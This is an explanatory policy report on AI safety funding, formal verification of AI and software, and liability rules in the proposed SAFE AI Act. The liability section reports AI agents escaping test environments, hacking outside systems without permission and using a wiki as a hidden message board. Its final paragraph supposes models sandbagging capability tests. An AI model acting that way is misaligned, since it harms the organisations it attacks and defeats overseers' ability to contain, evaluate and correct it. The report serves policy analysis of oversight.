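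The commitment of C$300 million (roughly US$220 million) is large for safety research but tiny for the AI industry. In January 2025, Microsoft said it would invest about US$80 billion in AI data centres in a single financial year, or about US$220 million a day. Private investment has grown since then, so in 2026 the entire commitment would cover less than a day of one large company's spending.

Training costs give a better idea of whether LawZero could build a full rival. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the training cost more than $100 million. If costs kept growing at their earlier rate of 2.4-fold a year, a leading model in 2026 would cost around $3.3 billion to train. The public money would pay for about a fifteenth of that. This is a rough extrapolation, but the public money would fall short even if the estimate were much too high.

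LawZero would also have to pay its staff out of the C$300 million, which would leave less for computing. If it employed 200 people at an average cost of C$200,000 a year, salaries would use C$200 million over five years and leave C$100 million for everything else.

LawZero can't save much by starting from another developer's model. Scientist AI can use the same kinds of network and chips as today's models, but Bengio and colleagues specify that its Predictor shouldn't start from a language model that has already learned to imitate people, so LawZero would have to pay for that early training again. Matching an older model gets cheaper every year, so with C$300 million LawZero could probably build a capable model some way behind the leaders, but it could not match the best agents across the full range of tasks.

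The stronger case for the grant is that it could make a later law practical. Early catalytic converters from outside suppliers made it harder for carmakers to insist that the 1970 emission limits were impossible to meet. If a serious accident persuaded governments to require independent guardrails on AI agents, a working version of Scientist AI could make it harder for AI companies to say the same. Without one, lawmakers would have to rely on the companies' account of what was possible. Having such a guardrail available could be worth far more than C$300 million even if it is unlikely to be needed, provided that it works.

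Public money could also pay for a fair comparison between a Scientist AI and a conventional model, which companies have little reason to fund. LawZero could train two models of the same size on the same underlying text with the same computing power, one in the usual way and one as a Scientist AI. Testers could then measure how much capability the safer design loses and how many harmful actions each model catches as a guardrail. As a cheaper first step, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an ordinary language model with their method. That wouldn't test the complete design, because the model would already have learned to imitate people, but it could show whether the method improves honesty and reasoning.

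The two governments would do well to have someone other than LawZero test Scientist AI. LawZero knows more about the system than any ministry does and now depends on public money to continue, much as Britain's Atomic Energy Authority did when it helped assess its own reactor. The governments could also release the money in stages, paying for a large training run only if smaller models do well in outside tests. Bengio's reputation is a good reason to fund the early stages, but by the time LawZero needs most of the money, there should be results to judge.

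## Public money for AI with mathematical safety guarantees

Britain has put public money into AI with mathematical safety guarantees, while Canada and Germany are funding AI systems designed to have no goals. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. When the programme launched, ARIA (2024) committed £59 million to it over four years. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in fields such as energy and clinical trials, with the kind of quantified safety that ARIA says people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

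His plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped that a working example would build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. It has since decided that this consensus is unlikely to form in time and has moved the programme into cybersecurity.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

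The gatekeeper was based on a method from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Yoshua Bengio co-authored. Under the paper's definition, a guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or that the chance of breaking it stays below a stated limit.

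Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom and a proven upper limit on the chance of failure at level 9. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to equations verified against the laws of physics. The highest-graded specification would capture everything people might want in every situation, and nobody expects to write one soon.

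They want proof because tests can miss flaws. OpenAI had experts test ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only while conditions stay the same. If a driverless car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only until other drivers learn that it always gives way and start cutting in front of it.

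### A controller for an island's power grid

Suppose an island's power grid is meant to run at 50 hertz. The frequency drops when customers use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. A neural network controls a large battery that pushes the frequency back towards 50. Under the specification, the chance that the frequency moves more than 0.5 hertz away from 50 must be less than 1% in any year.

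In the world model, the battery corrects the frequency by the amount the network sets. Then a disturbance, such as a factory starting up, moves the frequency by up to 0.25 hertz. The chance of a larger disturbance is at most one in 10 billion in any second.

The verifier first proves that the network's order leaves at most half of any deviation of up to 0.5 hertz, and the remaining steps are arithmetic.

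```
largest deviation after one second = (half of 0.5) + 0.25 = 0.5 hertz
```

A grid that starts a second within its limits therefore ends it within them, and the same argument applies to every second after that. Only a larger disturbance can cause a violation. Adding up the chance of such a disturbance in each of the year's about 31.5 million seconds gives an upper limit on the chance of a violation that year.

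```
chance of a violation in a year ≤ 31.5 million × (1 in 10 billion) = about 0.3%
```

The controller passes, and the proof covers every sequence of disturbances the model allows, including those no engineer would have thought to test. The proof did not require anyone to work out why the network outputs the commands it does.

It also relies on many unverified assumptions. The battery must be charged, the sensor must be accurate, and the computer must run the same network that the verifier examined. The hardest assumption to justify is the one-in-10-billion chance of a large disturbance each second. Ten years of records cover only about 315 million seconds. Even if they contain no large disturbance, the usual statistical rule supports only a limit of about one in 100 million per second, which raises the limit for a year from 0.3% to about 30%. To defend the lower figure, the engineers would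 need a theory of what causes large disturbances, and a storm or a cyberattack that hit two power lines at once could prove that theory wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a specification that holds in the model should hold in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million per second, that minimum is 92% for a day but only 7.5% for 30 days. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that the grid will get through a month without failing, though it doesn't show that a failure is likely. One remedy is a monitor that compares the grid with the model and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree.

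### Networks, outputs and software

The island's verifier proved something about the network itself, the most demanding kind of guarantee. This was possible because the network took a single number as input. Many networks are built from units that either pass a signal on or output zero, and a naive proof has to cover every combination of these two states. With 300 such units, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good methods skip nearly all of them, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network, and developers have to redo it whenever they retrain.

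Nora Ammann revised the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026 after taking over as director. In it, she accepts that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She proposes instead to train a second mathematical object, called a certificate, that is hard to find but easy to check. On the island, the size of the deviation serves as the certificate, because showing that it can never pass 0.5 is enough. For a real grid with thousands of changing quantities, an AI system would search for a combination of them that stays below a threshold as long as the grid is safe, and a small program would confirm the result. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active grants for this kind of mathematics.

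Nobody is close to producing such a certificate for a leading language model. These models are far larger, they accept any text as input, and no known formula separates harmful replies from harmless ones.

Checking a network's outputs one at a time is often easier than proving something about the network itself. An AI system might propose tomorrow's schedule for a country's power stations, and a checker could confirm that no power line would exceed its limit if demand were up to 5% higher than forecast. If a line with a limit of 100 megawatts would carry 94 at the forecast demand, and its load rises in proportion, the worst case is 98.7 and the schedule passes. If it would carry 96, the worst case is 100.8, so the schedule fails and the operator uses one from the old software. LawZero's guardrail would also check each proposed action before it is carried out, but it would estimate the probability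 of harm rather than prove that the action is safe.

Checking an AI's outputs works if the checker is fast, there is a safe fallback and somebody can calculate the outputs' consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a medical adviser, with a specification to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and a world model that includes the human body. Those aims are reasonable, but nobody can write the specification or the world model in a form that a verifier could use.

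The third possibility, which has advanced furthest, is to verify ordinary software that AI has written or helped to prove correct. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 30 times as many as the seL4 kernel needed in 2009. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, accepted the proofs. They apply to the machine instructions that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them.

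People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state what Signal's code should do and how the processor behaves, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. The description of the processor should be reusable for other programs. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team verified a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's code library.

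Lean would reject a false proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote the proofs. But a proof about a program doesn't establish anything about the AI system that wrote it. A model could write flawless encryption software and also help somebody attack a hospital.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and can at best give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world. His objection is strongest for the harms that worry people most. Engineers can model the frequency of a power grid well, but nobody has equations for how a new molecule affects the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

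Even so, they count DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier early projects. That is plausible if the specification is a list of forbidden sequences. It would be far harder to prove that a machine can't make anything dangerous, including pathogens nobody has seen.

One of their replies to the complaint that the world is too complex is that a model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, it doesn't have to predict what people will do if it allows for a range of behaviour and the proof covers all of it. The island's model treats disturbances this way. However, a wide enough range makes the proof impossible. If the engineers allow disturbances of 0.3 hertz, the largest deviation becomes 0.55 and the same controller fails. With people or economies, a cautious model might rule out every useful system.

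Another, less convincing reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The system's knowledge might be spread across billions of weights that nobody can audit. The system would also need to find only one plan that worked, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work.

Supporters of mathematical safety guarantees have to assume things about the world, and their best reply to this objection is that all safety methods do, but a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. If engineers assume that an event has a one in 10 billion chance of happening, a regulator can ask where that number came from, which is much more useful than asking whether they feel confident. The danger is that a minister will cite a calculated risk, such as 0.3%, without mentioning the assumption it depends on.

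Specifications are also hard to write. A requirement never to give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about what counts. Substitutes that are easier to measure tend to fail when a system optimizes for them. If the island's engineers let the controller disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency perfect by blacking out a village, and the proof would still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification has to be especially accurate when the system is good at finding ways to satisfy it.

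Proponents answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim for. That is true, but a company that trains a model on people's ratings doesn't usually claim to have proved anything, so gaps in its definition weaken its case for safety less. Their suggestion to specify the whole system instead of each part is more persuasive. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

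Finally, some attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Extending proofs down to the processor, as the Signal team began to do, prevents some of these attacks. Other attacks rely on tricking people or corrupting suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks using neither method account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so perfect software would leave most of the losses in place.

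### ARIA changes course

The original programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and real-world applications. For the machine learning, ARIA planned to give a single £18 million grant to a non-profit that would develop AI able to use the tools. Up to five teams received money for three and a half months to prepare proposals, and the final deadline was 1 October 2025.

ARIA did not award the grant. In an interview that November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA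 moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

In early 2026, the agency also cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems such as energy networks, although teams from the first round could finish their work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan had assumed companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, which would have left room for a safer way of providing it, but by 2026 companies were selling such AI to anyone.

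The replacement, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is a £20 million call for verified cybersecurity software that opened in May. Teams receive roughly £2.5–3.5 million each and work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, then an independent team attacks it for a week, and in the final week everyone reviews the results and chooses the next target. ARIA has funded eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first were due to start in September 2026 and the programme ends in late 2027, so there is little evidence yet of results.

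ARIA handled its mistake much better than Britain handled the AGR. It stopped within months of noticing that its assumptions were out of date, partly because it had no design of its own to defend and no half-built power stations to abandon. The episode still shows how quickly a regulator's knowledge can become outdated. A team that included some of the best-informed people in the field wrote a plan in early 2024, and less than two years later its director thought the largest planned grant was no longer worth making. If the same plan had been a legal requirement, changing it would have taken much longer.

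The new programme also has a smaller effect on AI design than the old one, which tried to create an alternative to releasing powerful AI directly to the public. It uses the leading companies' models to write proofs and protects other software against attacks by similar models. That may well be worth £59 million, but it does little to change how companies build AI. Dalrymple even expects the companies to train future models on ARIA's open-source tools, which would strengthen the leading design.

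### Proof gets cheaper faster than specification

The bet on commercial models looks good so far. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof checker, described in a June talk how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety check in the programming language Move. With help from Claude, he produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months, though he still had to supply the new ideas himself. Five months later, DeepMind's agents were writing proofs about Signal on their own.

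AI has also solved a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, each with a version for Lean. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large grid, but the new proofs establish that there is no comparably quick way to calculate the permanent using additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

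An AI system that can prove such a theorem can probably handle most of the proofs that software engineers need, which tend to be long and tedious rather than deep. But mathematicians had stated the problem exactly more than 40 years earlier, so the AI systems started with a specification that everyone accepted. In a 2025 test that ARIA cites, models also started with ready-made specifications, 12,504 in all, and had to write programs that provably met them. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean.

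Specifications are harder to get for new software. Suppose an engineer requires a firewall to let no unauthorised message through. A firewall that blocks everything meets that requirement, so she adds that authorised messages must get through. Then she has to specify how quickly, what happens when the memory fills up, and who may change the list of authorised senders. An attacker could exploit any of these details that she leaves out.

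AI can also help with specifications by drafting them, criticising them and finding cases where two versions conflict. For Signal, DeepMind used an agent to write the specifications with human guidance, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked autonomously. That difference is likely to last, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof but no program can check whether a specification matches what people wanted. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

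Suppose a project spends £90 on proof for every £10 on specification, and AI then makes proof 100 times cheaper and halves the cost of specification. The total falls from £100 to £5.90, of which specification accounts for £5, or about 85%. These figures are invented, but they show why verification can become much cheaper and still need scarce experts. A careless company would save money by letting an AI system write a weak specification and then prove that the software meets it.

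### What a state could require now

A government could reasonably require mathematical proof when a public specification already exists, more than one supplier could meet it, and the buyer can run the proof checker itself. Few uses of AI come close to meeting these conditions, but some of the software around AI does.

| Use | Who can write the specification? | What a state could do now |
|---|---|---|
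| Encryption code | Standards bodies, which have written much of it | Require proof in government contracts |
| Software that isolates critical systems or AI agents | Engineers, for a few properties | Require proof of those properties, plus attack tests |
| Schedules for power grids | Grid engineers, using existing models | Require an independent check of each schedule |
| Neural networks that control machinery | Engineers, for small systems | Fund proofs, and require a backup controller |
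| General-purpose AI agents | Nobody yet | Fund research |

Encryption is the best place to start because its standards state precisely what the code must calculate. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the company's current work to verify its own library against those standards. For software that isolates programs from one another, a government could begin with kernels such as seL4. In August 2026, seL4's developers completed the proof of isolation for another widely used type of processor (Proofcraft, 2026). The Signal result suggests that larger programs will be verified too, but it covers too little of the app to justify requiring verification of whole messaging services.

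Such a purchasing rule would avoid some of the Orange Book's delays, because Lean or a similar program can check a new version's proof without waiting for a committee, and AI can repair the proof when the code changes. Evaluators would still have to judge whether the specification was good enough, so the government should publish a standard one for each type of product and pay people to attack the results, as ARIA does. It should also keep funding open-source tools, because otherwise only companies with the strongest AI might be able to comply, and the rule would shut out their competitors.

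Grid schedules need a more cautious rule, because a check is only as reliable as the operator's model of the grid. An independent check of every schedule that AI proposes would cost little to require, since operators already know the limits of their lines, but it would be premature to require a proof about the neural network itself.

For general-purpose agents, a state can require proof about the software that confines them, such as the program that decides which files an agent may open. This proof would be valuable whatever the agent's goals, though it wouldn't stop an agent from misusing the files it was allowed to open. A law that demanded a proven limit on an agent's chance of causing serious harm would go too far, because nobody could meet it honestly. It would either ban such agents altogether or reward the company whose world model made the proof easiest.

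## Liability and design limits in the SAFE AI Act

A law can give developers a reason to choose less dangerous designs by making them pay for damage done by their general-purpose AI agents, even though no law can yet require proof that such agents are safe. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress, would impose this kind of liability and also let a regulator limit AI development directly.

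### The incidents behind the bills

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke into computer systems that nobody had given them permission to enter. The best-known case, the July attack on Hugging Face, began when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts. The institute's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents in that attack at 700 and lists other incidents:

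- OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki as a hidden message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government.
- Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.
- Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests in May.

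Within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" bill. Lieu's office quotes him describing a shift "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", which is roughly the difference between non-agentic and agentic designs.

It was unclear who would pay for such attacks. The White House wanted to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but experts doubted that American law covered rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hacking laws mostly punish people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicted disputes over who would pay for damage.

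Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* first reported. The SAFE AI Act went further than either bill by adding rules that apply before anyone is harmed.

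### What the SAFE AI Act would do

US Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. The outline included safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and it left states free to pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Jacobs justified the proposal by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

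A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its main provisions, several of which could affect architecture.

| Provision in the draft | Possible effect on architecture |
|---|---|
| Developers are liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties | Designs that act on their own become more expensive |
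| Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external use | Officials get evidence for comparing designs |
| Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | A design that can't meet the standards is ruled out |
| The regulator can limit the growth of capabilities, or the inputs to development | The leading design slows down, or designs that need fewer inputs gain an advantage |
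| The regulator can require human oversight | Designs that people can't supervise may be ruled out |

None of these provisions names an architecture. The last comes closest, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think that this power and the growth limits would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The oversight power might also extend to model design. A person who approves an agent's steps without being able to follow its reasoning hardly provides meaningful oversight, so CAISI could try to use the clause to demand readable reasoning. Whether a court would accept that depends on the final wording.

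Two other bills would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is roughly what the Trump administration already does. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation praised an earlier version for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law so the rules could change with the technology.

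Both bills rely on independent organisations to check companies, whereas SAFE would use government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different framework, noted that there are only about five frontier labs and that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. Using government staff is probably also better for learning which designs are safer, because the same officials could test unreleased models from several rival companies.

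### How liability could change the choice of design

Suppose a company can build either of two AI systems. An agentic design would earn $120 million but has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. A safer design would earn $90 million and has a 0.1% chance of causing the same harm. The table shows what the company can expect to keep, in millions of dollars.

| What the company owes after a disaster | Agentic design | Safer design | Company's choice |
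|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 90 | Agentic |
| The full 5,000 | 120 − 50 = 70 | 90 − 5 = 85 | Safer |
| 5,000, but it can pay only 1,000 | 120 − 10 = 110 | 90 − 1 = 89 | Agentic |

Under full strict liability, the company switches to the safer design without any official telling it to. But if it can pay only 1,000 before going bankrupt, it goes back to the agentic design, because others would bear the rest of the loss.

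```
earnings given up by choosing the safer design = 120 − 90 = 30
reduction in the chance of a disaster = 1% − 0.1% = 0.9%
payment needed to change the choice = 30 ÷ 0.9% = about 3,333
```

The company therefore has to expect to pay for at least two-thirds of the harm. The calculation is the same whether the shortfall comes from bankruptcy, victims who can't prove their case, or courts that award too little.

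The company also has to estimate the risk correctly. If it thought the agentic design had only a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, it would expect to keep 95 and would build it. This is a real weakness, since the companies whose agents escaped from tests in 2026 had evidently misjudged something. But strict liability does give a developer a reason to learn more about its own system.

A duty of care would have less influence on design. Senate negotiators proposed one in September 2026, in a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under such a duty, a company pays only if it was careless. Courts tend to ask whether a company was careful in what it did, and less often whether it should have built something else. A developer that fitted all the usual safeguards to its agents might therefore owe nothing for the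 remaining risk, and the agentic design would again look better.

Courts sometimes compare designs. Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, people who claim that an AI product's design was defective would usually have to prove that the developer could have reduced the risk with a "reasonable alternative design". That would be much easier to prove if a system such as Scientist AI already worked. Under this test, judges and juries would choose between designs case by case, with less expertise than a specialised agency. Strict liability avoids the comparison because the victim needs to show only that the model caused the harm.

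Critics worry that liability would destroy useful products. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* compares general-purpose AI to electric motors. It argues that if motor makers were liable for every bomb that contained a motor, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and there would be no blenders or dialysis machines. This is a good argument against making developers pay for everything their customers do. It is weaker against the SAFE clause, which covers a model's own unintended actions, such as breaking into another company's computers, because motors do nothing comparable.

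A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. In the example, the agentic design would still make 70 after paying for its expected harm, so a company with no safer option would build it anyway. However, the company pays for all the harm but doesn't collect all the benefit. If customers gained 100 from the agentic design beyond what they paid, and only 50 from the safer one, society would do better with the agentic design (170 against 135), but strict liability would still push the company towards the safer one.

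### When a company cannot pay

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed ways around the bankruptcy problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat developing the most dangerous AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, to which American courts already apply strict liability. He would also require developers to carry insurance and expand the use of punitive damages.

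If the company in the example has to insure against the full 5,000, a fair premium is 50 for the agentic design and 5 for the safer one. The company must pay the premium in advance, so it can't count on bankruptcy to limit its costs. It therefore prefers the safer design, which is worth 85 to it, compared with 70 for the agentic one.

This works only if the insurer can tell the designs apart. If it charged 27.5 for either one, the company would be left with 92.5 from the agentic design and only 62.5 from the safer one. Insurers would learn very little from claims, because even if the 1% chance is an annual one, five companies using the agentic design would cause an average of one disaster every 20 years. Insurers would have to study the designs and would face much the same knowledge problem as a regulator, though they would at least lose their own money if they got it wrong.

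Courts normally award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm done, only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would let courts award them without either when a smaller accident shows that a developer had been running a risk too large to insure. Suppose the agentic design also has a 10% chance of a smaller accident that does 20 of damage, and the safer design has a 1% chance of one. After a disaster, 4,000 of the 5,000 in damage would go unpaid. Since the agentic design has a 1% chance of disaster, its expected unpaid damage is 1% × 4,000, or 40. A court could make up for this by adding 400 to the damages for each small accident, since 10% × 400 is also 40.

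```
agentic design: 120 − (1% × 1,000) − (10% × 420) = 68
safer design:    90 − (0.1% × 1,000) − (1% × 420) = 84.8
```

The company now chooses the safer design, and it can afford the 420 if an accident happens. American courts might not allow punitive damages this large, though. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional, and here they are 20 times. At nine times, the agentic design again comes out ahead, 90 to 87. A court would also have to estimate how likely a disaster was when none had happened.

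The 2026 incidents are a good argument for trying something like this. Australia's prime minister said the Medicare breach had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ordinary damages for minor effects would hardly change how a company as large as OpenAI designs its agents.

### A higher price for autonomy

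Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would make developers' liability depend on how their systems are designed. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Today's leading agents have all three properties. Developers of such systems would face strict liability that is also joint and several, meaning that a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. Systems that lacked at least one of the properties could qualify for safe harbours, or milder rules. For example, a driverless car is autonomous but not general, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be highly intelligent but is neither general nor autonomous.

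The safe harbour itself would add little to the incentive. In the example, the safer design's expected liability is only 5, so removing that liability raises the design's value from 85 to 90, while strict liability lowers the agentic design's value by 50. A safe harbour would mainly assure developers of narrower systems that no lawsuit could ruin them. That may matter a lot to a start-up, but it also weakens developers' reason to make those systems safer.

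Aguirre's rule requires the state to decide where autonomy begins. A short program can turn a predictor into an agent, so a developer could stay within the safe harbour by selling a predictor and leaving its customers to write the program. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the Future of Life Institute's model law for US states, which avoids this problem because its scope does not depend on autonomy. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and it excludes narrow, single-task tools. The developer would be liable even if the model "acted on its own", and contracts that made customers cover the developer's losses would be void.

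Under this law, a company could reduce its liability by building narrow tools, but a large general-purpose predictor such as Scientist AI would benefit only from being less likely to cause harm. Strict liability would apply only to catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, which are the harms companies are least able to pay for. The Medicare breach would fall far below the threshold. Weil's approach of punishing smaller incidents that warn of larger ones seems better suited to changing designs before a catastrophe.

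Some scholars would instead make the people who use an AI agent liable for what it does, as employers are for their employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. Users can supervise an agent but can't change its architecture, so this liability would affect design only through which agents they were willing to buy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. In its mathematical model, one AI provider sells to several competing companies and may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The model covers minor errors rather than catastrophes. In the model, a very strict safety requirement could also drive the provider out of the market.

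### Proof and slow courts

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that a developer was careless, but they still have to show that its model caused the harm. That may be simple when an agent leaves traces on the victim's computers, but if an AI system helped somebody make a pathogen, the people who fell ill might never learn which system it was. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes in the full text of its model law that developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. Victims may not even know about an attack. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

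In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed a link between a company's fault and what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have had only a modest effect on AI design, since victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

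The revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to defective software, including AI, sold in the EU from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

The SAFE AI Act could help more with proof. Incident reports would alert victims, and evaluators inside the company would already have studied the model's design and test results. But the evaluators' findings would help in court only if the law let victims use them.

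Courts are also slow. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The amount wasn't final until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut it to about $500 million. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a judgment after 19 years would concern a design long out of use. A delayed payment also deters less. If the company in the example could earn 10% a year on its money, a payment of 5,000 in ten years would cost it only about 1,930 today, and it would choose the agentic design unless the court added interest.

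Liability can influence a company before a court rules, because directors, lenders and insurers try to anticipate what the company might owe. The pressure would be stronger if Congress made developers clearly liable for what their agents do, instead of leaving courts to work it out from laws about human hackers.

### Limits set in advance

Liability is a weak deterrent when a disaster would bankrupt the company many times over. In 1957, for example, a US government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped liability at the combined $560 million, or 8% of the study's worst case. The cap was the same for every type of reactor, so owners had little financial reason to pay for a design that made the worst accidents rarer.

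For harms on that scale, the SAFE draft relies on the regulator to act beforehand. CAISI could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of frontier models, or limit what companies put into developing them. Slower growth would give researchers more time to develop safer alternatives, but whether those alternatives could catch up would depend on the form of the limit. Suppose the leading agents score 100 on some measure of capability and a safer design scores 40. If neither may improve by more than 25% in a year, they reach 125 and 50, and the safer design is still 60% behind. A ceiling of 125 for every model would let the safer design catch up as fast as its developers could improve it. The draft's power covers frontier models, so a design that was far enough behind might be exempt from either limit until it became competitive.

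If companies can't use more computing power, they have more reason to adopt designs that get better results from the same amount. Recurrent depth is one of these, so a rule that limits inputs to slow AI down could also make its reasoning harder to read. CAISI could prevent this by setting requirements for human oversight at the same time.

A limit on capability would also be harder to enforce than an emission limit, because a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly, and its developer would benefit from the low score. Evaluators inside the company could look for this by comparing test results with the work the company's own staff get from the model.

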